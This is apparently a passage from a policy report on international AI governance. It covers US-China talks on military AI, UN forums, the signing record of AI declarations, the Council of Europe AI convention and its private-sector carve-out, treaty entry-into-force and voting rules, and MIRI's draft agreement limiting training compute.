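The channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. On 10 November, Bessent said that the next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

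Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main reported result was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation may begin without human involvement. The first version would cover an AI system that selects individual targets, but the second might not if a commander had approved the whole operation.

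No written statement issued after the meeting contained the understanding, according to VOA. China's account was more general. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also has a precedent. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment in writing.

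In his reported remarks on the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent did not say whether the incident channel had opened. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but also that whoever won in AI would win overall. His administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and the American-led Pax Silica coalition had just signed a declaration on protecting its supply chains. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

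### The forums of the United Nations

The UN offers an alternative open to all its members. It invited all 193 to the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, where an independent scientific panel presented its first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). On the day of the September call, the panel published its first brief on a single theme, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

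The dialogue is for discussion and the panel assesses evidence, but neither can impose duties on a developer. Their main advantage over a plurilateral declaration is that both host states already belong to the UN, so nobody has to persuade them to join a new group. But any text meant to satisfy all 193 members would face the same pressure towards vague wording as a summit declaration, and many more governments could object to it.

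### Weak demands or a change of government

The table compares ten declarations. "General" means signatories mainly endorsed principles or agreed to cooperate, and "specific" means they supported identifiable measures, such as testing or human control of nuclear weapons.

| Declaration | Demands | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague (February 2023) | General | Signed | Signed |
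| US Political Declaration (2023) | Specific | Signed | Did not sign |
| Bletchley (November 2023) | General | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement (May 2024) | Specific | Signed | Did not sign |
| REAIM, Seoul (September 2024) | Specific | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris AI Action Summit (February 2025) | General | Did not sign | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña (February 2026) | Specific | Did not sign | Did not sign |
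| New Delhi (February 2026) | General | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Specific | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Specific | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China, which had the same leader throughout, signed all four general texts and none of the six specific ones. This fits the idea that a state with leading AI developers signs texts that commit it to little.

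The United States signed all five texts under Biden, three of them specific, but only one out of five under Trump. The change of government seems to explain this better than the texts' demands do, especially as the United States refused the 2025 Paris statement, which contained few demands. But a year later the same administration signed the New Delhi text, which concentrated on growth and access to technology. Light demands appear to be necessary but not sufficient for this administration to sign, and the purpose of a text also matters.

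Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence. Classifying a text as general or specific is a matter of judgement, and who drafted it also affects who signs. The United States wrote one of the texts it signed, and close American allies organised most of the others from the Biden years. China may have stayed out of some of them because of who wrote or organised them rather than because of their content.

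The pattern is still a problem for the sponsors of declarations, because no specific text in the table has both host states' signatures. The two governments have come closest to a specific promise in private talks with each other about human control of military decisions, but they did not put this in writing in 2026.

### First steps or substitutes for binding rules

Supporters of weak declarations see them as a first step. Governments that disagree about rules can still agree on terminology, get used to meeting and learn what others will accept. The Bletchley meeting led to further summits and an international scientific report on AI safety, and the Seoul meeting led to the network of institutes. Natorski quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who had earlier hoped that international forums would let states signal a sincere commitment to shared and beneficial development.

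Non-binding declarations can lead to binding treaties, but the process can be slow and partial. The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. States used it as the basis for two binding covenants, which they completed in 1966 and which entered into force in 1976. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

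A delay of decades would matter more with AI. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the speeches at the UN in September but argued that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Critics also fear that declarations replace binding rules. A government that has signed a declaration can tell its voters that it has acted, and officials who spend a year negotiating a summit text have less time for a treaty. The warning by Downs and colleagues about shallow treaties also applies to declarations, since a state can keep a weak promise without changing much.

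There is limited evidence that non-binding declarations replace binding agreements. The Council of Europe negotiated its binding convention during the same months as the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the United States signed it, so the declarations did not prevent that treaty. There is also no sign that the two host states would have accepted binding limits on their developers without the summits.

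The evidence for gradual progress is also weak. If declarations were leading the United States and China towards stronger duties, later texts should demand more and both states should still sign them. The REAIM process is the most direct test of this, because its summits moved from general principles to specific measures. China stopped signing at the second summit and the United States at the third.

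## The Council of Europe's AI convention and its non-European signatories

The Council of Europe's convention is the main attempt so far by a regional body to bring a state with leading AI developers into a binding AI treaty. The United States helped to write it, got its main demand and signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. More than two years later, it has not ratified the convention.

### The talks and the eleven outside states

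The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. Respondents to a 2021 consultation broadly supported a binding instrument but disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly. A second committee took over in 2022 to draft the text. GPPi, which interviewed seven people involved in or familiar with the process, found that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks at first. The EU had not settled its own AI Act, and its governments gave the Commission a negotiating mandate only in November 2022. Serious negotiation ran from spring 2023 to March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

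Eleven states that are not members of the Council of Europe took part in drafting the convention: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. China, India and Russia did not take part. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the eleven were interested states that shared the organisation's values and aims.

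Only the Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote, but GPPi found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. Much of the American influence came from the freedom to stay out of the convention. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), European governments wanted American support because the leading AI companies are American.

The Biden administration had its own reasons to take part. GPPi's interviewees described the treaty as a way for democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, and as a tool in the rivalry with China. But Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so American negotiators could promise only what the president could order under existing law. That covered federal agencies and their contractors but not the rest of the private sector.

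### The choice over private companies

An early text, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever operated it. By the draft of December 2023, negotiators were considering three options:

- Option A kept the broad scope.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and to entities acting on their behalf, and required only "appropriate steps" on other private entities.
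- Option C covered everyone but allowed states to deal with the risks from private entities progressively.

The talks stalled in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They wanted the treaty to cover a country's companies only if its government opted to include them. The EU wanted it to cover companies unless a government opted to exempt them.

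Article 3(1) of the final convention is closest to option B. Under subparagraph (a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Under subparagraph (b), it must "address risks and impacts" from all other private actors. It can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do.

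If a company sells the same screening software to a city housing office and a private landlord, the convention applies in full to the city's use, which falls under subparagraph (a). The landlord's use falls under subparagraph (b), so one party might apply the same rules to it while another relies on a voluntary code for the property industry. Most of what leading AI developers sell, such as chatbot access for the public, also falls under subparagraph (b).

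GPPi describes this outcome as a victory for the opt-in, which is broadly right, although no party may ignore private companies altogether. The remaining duty is light, since the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures and does not necessarily call for new legislation. However, the European Commission secured a declaration requirement, so each party must at least state its choice publicly.

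### National security, defence and research

The United States wanted the treaty to cover more of national security than the EU did, so American pressure does not explain every gap in it. GPPi reports that American officials hoped a wider scope would keep out states such as China, which would have to accept limits on their security services to join. They also argued that countries that respect human rights should not make exceptions for themselves.

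EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had already insisted on exempting it from the AI Act. They did not give the Commission a mandate to include it in the convention, and the United States eventually gave way.

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. One option in the December 2023 draft was stricter, exempting only "essential" security interests, and only if the activities complied with international law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake, according to the explanatory report.

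The exclusion of research may matter more for the leading developers. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic resisted detailed rules on research because they feared such rules would hold back innovation.

The convention therefore makes little use of a host state's power to set conditions during training. A company could train a very capable model and test it in isolation without falling under the treaty, even in a country that applied it fully to companies. A test in which an AI agent broke into outside computer systems might bring the work within scope. Once the company released the model, its design and development would in principle also have to comply, according to the explanatory report, but the training would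 already be over.

### The wording of the duties

Many of the convention's duties begin "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures", and "maintain" allows a state to count laws it already has. The explanatory report also accepts guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures where a party considers them appropriate. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) concludes that states may implement the convention as they see fit.

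Some duties also became weaker as the drafting went on:

| Subject | Draft of July 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| People dealing with an AI system | They have a right to know this unless it is obvious | Each party must "seek to ensure" that they are told, as appropriate for the context |
| Bans on certain uses | Each party must create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium, ban or other measure |
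| Safety and security | Each party must take measures to ensure adequate requirements | Each party must take measures, as appropriate, to promote reliability, and these could include security requirements |
| Work to reduce risks | Each party must require publication of information about it, where appropriate | Each party must require documentation, with no duty to publish |

The table exaggerates how far governments retreated, because these July provisions were the committee chair's proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed. The December draft still contained articles on protecting whistleblowers and on preserving health and the environment, which the final text lacks. A few provisions became firmer. The July draft mentioned testing only before a system's first use, while the final text also provides for testing after significant changes, where appropriate.

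The convention has no court of its own, and parties must settle disagreements about its meaning through negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance and report to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of member governments, within two years of joining. A state can leave with little more than three months' notice.

### Whether the concessions were worth making

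Civil society groups argued throughout the talks that private companies cause most of the risks the treaty was supposed to address. In Canada, campaigners and academics told their government that the same rules should apply to everyone, according to CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, unanimously called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to close it by choosing to apply the convention fully to private actors.

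Companies' behaviour gives the critics some support. GPPi found that considerably fewer company representatives attended the main sessions after the July 2023 draft came out. American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and European ones would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

Defenders of the compromise replied that a stricter text would have had fewer signatories. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation to an ambitious treaty that few countries outside Europe would join. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* said during the final round of talks that the treaty would have less power and reach without American, Canadian and Japanese signatures.

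All five states that had reportedly threatened to stay out later signed. That is consistent with this reply but does not prove it, since some of them might eventually have accepted a stricter text. Without those five, the treaty would have 16 signatories instead of 21 and would lack four of the G7 countries.

A stricter text would also have added less in Europe than its supporters hoped. The EU's 27 members already had binding rules for companies in the AI Act, and Norway chose to apply the convention fully to companies. The extra duties would have fallen mainly on about a dozen other European states, none of which hosts a leading developer.

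Under the joining condition R + A + P ≥ C, the drafters had few ways to attract the United States except to lower C, the cost of joining. A was small because members receive no chips or special market access, and P was zero because members do not penalize outsiders. R was also low because China was not in the talks, so an American promise would not have brought Chinese restraint in return.

Letting each member choose how to apply the treaty to private companies also resembles Gilligan's answer to the trade-off between depth and breadth, since members can accept different levels of duty. Norway can do more than the minimum without waiting for the United States. This makes the treaty easier to join, but a state where AI developers are based can choose the lightest version of the duties that matter most for them.

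The weakest part of the defence is its reliance on signatures. The drafters changed the treaty for every future party in exchange for a signature that imposes almost no duties. They could restore stronger wording later, but an amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and the acceptance of every party. The United States, Japan or Britain could each block the change, but only if it had become a party by then.

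### Who can join, and what this means for China

Article 30 allows the EU, the 46 members of the Council of Europe and the 11 non-member states that helped draft the treaty to sign it at any time, and none of them needs permission to sign or ratify. Five of the 11 non-member states have signed.

Every other state must accede by invitation under Article 31. This involves four steps:

1. The convention enters into force.
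2. The Committee of Ministers consults the parties, and all of them consent to the invitation.
3. The committee approves the invitation by a two-thirds majority, with the votes of all the parties that have a seat on it.
4. The invited state deposits its instrument of accession, and the convention begins to bind it after the same waiting period as for entry into force.

China can join the convention only by invitation, and it cannot be invited yet because the convention is not in force. PACE described the convention as open to all states worldwide, which is true only in the sense that any state could be invited.

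Only parties can veto an invitation, so the United States, as a signatory, currently has no say over whether China may join. It would gain a veto if it ratified. A government that saw the treaty partly as a tool in its rivalry with China might value that power, although the EU and every other party would hold the same veto.

The convention's content would also be an obstacle to China joining. Parties must protect the separation of powers, judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely, and the preamble opposes the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship. A European government that wanted to refuse China could easily cite these provisions, and China has no obvious reason to apply. The joining rules therefore suit a group of like-minded democracies and make it very unlikely that both host states will belong to the same treaty.

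### The five ratifications

The rule that three of the five ratifications must come from member states follows the Council of Europe's usual practice, according to the explanatory report.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from member states such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. Ratification by the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel would bring the total to five but would not bring the convention into force, because none of them is a member state.

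Under this condition, the host state cannot delay the treaty, and the treaty can take effect without the country whose participation the drafters worked hardest to secure. Other treaties make entry into force depend on particular states or on a share of the activity they regulate.

The signatures and the single ratification came in this order, according to the Treaty Database:

| Date | Event | Total signatories |
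|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, the EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain and the United States sign | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro signs | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein signs | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland signs | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine signs | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay signs | 17 |
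| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina signs | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia signs | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia signs | 20 |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania signs | 21 |

Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have now signed. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

The database showed no further change by 23 October 2026. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027, so the convention was not in force in December 2026.

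According to the official record, Britain and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France has not signed separately from the EU. Some websites contradict this record. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claims that all three countries had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

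The delay is not unusual for the organisation. Its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which had the same ratification condition, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force about two years and seven months later, in July 2004. The AI convention would match that pace if it entered into force in April 2027. However, AI systems have changed much faster than most subjects of treaties, so a delay of ordinary length may do more harm.

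### What the EU and Ukraine have declared

When they sign or ratify the convention, parties must declare how they will deal with private companies. By October 2026, only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had made this declaration.

The EU has promised to apply the convention, through the AI Act, to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. Other EU laws may contribute. Under a draft of the ratification decision published by EU Monitor, the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing EU law. The convention therefore makes existing EU rules an international commitment without adding separate duties for companies.

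Ukraine chose the other option, promising in its declaration to take "other appropriate measures" for private actors, consistent with the convention's purpose. The declaration does not name any law or describe the measures.

For example, if private banks in Paris and Kyiv both used AI to decide who received a loan, the EU would have to apply the convention's principles to the Paris bank through the AI Act. Ukraine, once it had ratified, would also have to address the risk from the Kyiv bank's system, but it could rely on existing discrimination law, administrative supervision or a voluntary code. Both approaches would comply with the treaty. Ukraine can also change its declaration later, and according to the explanatory report, states that choose this route are expected to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves.

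For an American developer that sells models in the EU, the EU's declaration therefore matters more than the American signature.

### The American signature since January 2025

President Trump took office less than five months after the United States signed the convention. His administration has not ratified it, and a government official who took part in the negotiations told GPPi in 2025 that ratification under Trump was highly unlikely. The administration's later statements, including its rejection of global AI governance at the New Delhi summit, also suggest that ratification is unlikely.

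U.S. policy has also changed since the signing. Biden's negotiators accepted duties on the government's own use of AI because these matched his executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded. The convention's rules for public authorities would therefore require more of the present administration than of the one that signed it.

The United States has not withdrawn its signature, which was still on the register in October 2026. It has made no declaration on private companies and does not have to make one unless it ratifies. As GPPi points out, this timing let the Biden administration sign a human rights treaty without openly exempting American companies from it.

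By remaining only a signatory, the United States gives up influence over how the treaty works. Only parties belong to the Conference of the Parties, which must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Parties may invite signatories to share information, but signatories have no vote. GPPi expects EU members to form the largest group among the early ratifiers. Joining would cost the United States a modest amount, because parties from outside the Council of Europe must help to pay for the conference.

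GPPi also warned that American absence could make the treaty less attractive to other states. Ten states have signed since Trump took office, but Canada and Japan did so within about three weeks of his inauguration, after taking part in the talks, and most of the later signatories have small AI industries. None of the ten has ratified, and it is not yet clear whether this reflects American absence or the usual delays of national procedures.

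A future American government could still ratify the treaty without restarting the process. The United States signed the cybercrime convention in 2001 and ratified it in 2006, so a gap of several years between signing and ratifying does not rule out membership. The government would not need an invitation or any other party's consent, but it would need enough domestic support to ratify. It would also have to choose how to deal with private companies, and the text would allow voluntary measures.

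## Treaty clauses on entry into force, voting and withdrawal

A treaty's rules on entry into force, voting and withdrawal can give a state with leading AI developers a veto, or let other states go ahead without it. The Council of Europe's five-ratification rule does the latter. Other treaties have required ratification by named states, or by states accounting for a set share of the regulated activity, before they enter into force.

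### A simple count of ratifications

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 needed 40 ratifications to take effect, which it did in March 1999, about 15 months after it opened for signature. The United States, China and Russia, which all had large stocks of mines, never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, mainly because they feared an attack by Russia, which the treaty did not bind.

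A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications, whichever states they come from, can also put pressure on a powerful state by setting a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after its 65th ratification, which came from Hungary in October 1996. The United States had helped to write the convention but had not ratified it. If it stayed out, it would have no seat on the first executive council, and its chemical companies would face trade restrictions. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect. Russia ratified it in November.

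The deadline worked because members could withhold benefits from states that stayed out (A) and impose penalties on them (P), two of the terms in the joining condition R + A + P ≥ C. The Council of Europe's AI convention has almost no such benefits or penalties, so its entry into force would put little pressure on the United States to join.

### The test ban treaty's list of 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. An annex names 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Britain, China and Russia insisted on including India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974. The requirement was meant to bring India into the treaty, but India objected to the pressure and refused to sign, which is enough to keep the treaty from taking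 effect.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although 178 states had ratified it by 2025. Nine of the 44 named states are missing:

- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The American Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position.

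The treaty has still had some effect. Its signatories pay for a worldwide monitoring network that detected all six North Korean tests, and no other country openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1998 and 2025. But nobody can order an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

A treaty that requires ratification by every state on a long list can easily fail to enter into force, even when almost all of them support it. If each of 44 states independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.98<sup>44</sup>, or about 41 percent. With two states, it would be 96 percent.

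The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, needed ratification by only three named states (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and 40 others. It took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China already had nuclear weapons but were not among the named states, so the treaty could take effect without them. Both joined in 1992.

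An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states. This would put into law the promise to be bound only if both host states join, but either one could prevent the treaty from entering into force indefinitely.

### Kyoto's 55 percent rule

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 ratifications to enter into force but did not specify which states had to ratify. The industrialised countries that ratified had to account for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The required number of countries was easier to reach than the emissions threshold, and Iceland's ratification met it in May 2002.

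The United States had produced 36.1 percent of the group's emissions, Russia 17.4 percent, Japan 8.5 percent and Australia 2.1 percent. The 15 countries then in the EU had produced 24.2 percent between them. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, which changed the position of everyone else:

| Countries staying out | Share held by the rest | Can the protocol start? |
|---|---|---|
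| The United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| The United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, just |
| The United States, Australia and Japan | 53.3% | No |
| The United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

At first, neither the United States nor Russia had a veto, because the other countries could reach 55 percent as long as one of the two joined them. Once the United States stayed out, Russia alone could block the protocol. By 2004, the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for 44.2 percent, and Russia's share would raise this to 61.6 percent.

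Russia used its position well. The protocol already allowed it to emit as much as in 1990. Its industry had since shrunk and its emissions had fallen by about a third, so it expected to have spare permits to sell. In May 2004 the EU also agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, and it took effect in February 2005.

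The EU could also have blocked the protocol, since the total would have fallen to 39.7 percent without the EU and the United States. The EU gained little from this power because a veto gives a government the most leverage when others believe it might use it, and everyone knew the EU wanted the protocol to succeed.

### The same arithmetic for AI compute

Suppose that a treaty starts when its members hold a share T of the world's AI compute. If one state holds a share s, all the others together hold 1 − s. They cannot reach the threshold without that state whenever

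T > 1 − s

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues measured the shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), using a dataset of 500 systems. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. The American figure matches the one that Deutsche Welle reported, which put Europe at about 5 percent. With these shares, different thresholds would give vetoes to different states:

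| Threshold | Most that members can reach without the United States | Most that they can reach without China | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 85% | Neither |
| 55% | 25% | 85% | The United States |
| 90% | 25% | 85% | Both |

The United States could block entry into force at any compute threshold above 25 percent, but China could do so only above 85 percent. If the treaty copied the Kyoto Protocol's 55 percent threshold, it could not enter into force without the United States, whose ratification alone would meet the compute condition. A treaty that China rejected could then enter into force once the United States and enough small states had ratified it.

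A threshold of 20 percent of world compute could still give China a veto, like the one Russia held over the Kyoto Protocol in 2004. If the United States stayed out, the other countries would have 25 percent of world compute with China and 10 percent without it, so they could not bring the treaty into force unless China agreed.

Only a threshold above 85 percent requires both host states. Above 95 percent, Europe would also gain a veto if its members acted together. The usable range is therefore between 85 and 95 percent, and the measurements are not good enough to set a threshold within such a narrow range. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. If China's true share were 9 percent, everyone else could meet a 90 percent threshold without it.

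Drafters would also have to decide whether an American-owned data centre in the Gulf counts as American compute. Kyoto avoided later arguments by fixing each country's 1990 emissions in a table. A fixed table would suit AI less well because, according to Pilz and colleagues, the performance of the leading systems has doubled about every nine months. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in three years, and each country's share could change a great deal in that time. If drafters used current figures instead, governments would have a reason to exaggerate their compute to gain a veto, or to hide it from inspectors.

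Naming the two host states would be simpler and have the same legal effect. A weighted threshold makes more sense for a treaty meant to enter into force without them, and in that case compute is a poor measure. One proposal for an agreement among other states sets the threshold at 20 percent of world GDP and population.

### Seats and votes

Once a treaty is in force, the host states will care about who can outvote them. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) reports that agreements typically give each member state one vote. The main exception it describes is that a regional organisation such as the EU may vote on behalf of its members. In a conference of 100 states, the United States and China would have two votes between them, although they hold about 90 percent of the measured compute.

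Treaty drafters have found several ways to give powerful states more influence. The UN Security Council has permanent seats for the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, each with a veto. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, the states most advanced in nuclear technology can rely on a seat on the 35-member Board, but they have no veto and need a majority to pass a decision. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten most advanced IAEA members, plus the most advanced member from any region those ten leave out. This usually fills 13 seats, and the agency's general conference elects the other 22.

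The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, reserves some of its 36 council seats for states with a particular economic interest. Group A consists of large consumers or importers of the relevant minerals, and Group B of large investors in seabed mining. The Authority has elected Italy and Russia to Group A and France, Germany and South Korea to Group B for four years from January 2027 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). A majority of either group can block an important decision even if two-thirds of the whole council supports it.

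In 1994 negotiators also promised a Group A seat to the country that then had the largest economy, if it wanted one. That country, the United States, has never joined. A guaranteed seat removes one reason to stay out but cannot make up for objections to the treaty itself.

Votes can also be weighted by members' financial contributions. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent. As with the thresholds for entry into force, the other members cannot reach the required share without the United States, because together they have only about 83.5 percent.

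*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research group Forethought, proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, modelled mainly on Intelsat. Intelsat was an international satellite organisation whose members' votes reflected their investment, so the United States started with a majority. Forethought suggests the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founders, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their place in the chip supply chain. The founders would include one state with leading AI developers and most of the chip suppliers, but not China.

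### How states leave

Most security treaties let a member leave after a notice period, which is three months in the NPT, 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, six months in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and a year in the Outer Space Treaty. Easy exit makes a treaty less risky to join, because a government can reverse its decision, but it also makes the treaty less valuable to each member, because its rivals can leave too.

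Article X of the NPT allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member must explain these events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it alone judges whether its interests are in danger, and nobody has to accept its explanation.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection after receiving intelligence about plutonium that North Korea had not declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only the one remaining day had to pass. Other parties disputed this claim and have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member.

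North Korea built up nuclear technology while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept it when it left. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council sanctions that followed did not end the programme. An AI treaty would face the same problem if a host state could spend years collecting chips under the treaty's protection, give notice of withdrawal, and begin a large training run on the day its duties ended.

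A host state's departure would not normally end the treaty for everyone else. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not terminate merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force. If the United States and China each joined on condition that the other did, and China later left, the United States would still be bound until it left too. To make that condition last, drafters would have to add a clause that suspends either host state's duties while the other is not a party.

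### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, has drafted an agreement that requires both host states, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text, with notes on each of its 15 articles. The two countries would lead a coalition, open to all others, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

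Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China because neither could achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two governments together to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where necessary.

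An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and act only when both countries agreed. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and review training runs day to day. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

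The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, except for activities that the technical body judges safe |

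Developers could continue to run existing models, but could not give them more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training. The upper limit is very low by current standards. California's threshold for a frontier model is a hundred times higher, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

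To enforce these limits, the agreement would give members 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared and monitored facilities. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, 16 such chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so it would be hard to carry out a prohibited run in secret with a group of chips just under the threshold. The agreement would also ban research that makes training much more efficient.

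Under Article I of the agreement, only members would have the right to own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Those states could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues suggest ending these rentals too if necessary.

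Members could take stronger action against a state or company that tried to build superintelligence. They would start with measures such as sanctions, but the agreement also permits cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A member could act on credible evidence without the council's permission, and the council would review the action afterwards.

### Amendment, inspection and exit in the MIRI agreement

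Several of the agreement's deadlines run from the day it takes effect, but none of its 15 articles sets the conditions for entry into force. Its institutions could not work as written without both host states, so in practice it resembles a treaty that cannot take effect until two named states have joined. A final text would still need to include this condition and specify whether the two states would be bound before any others joined.

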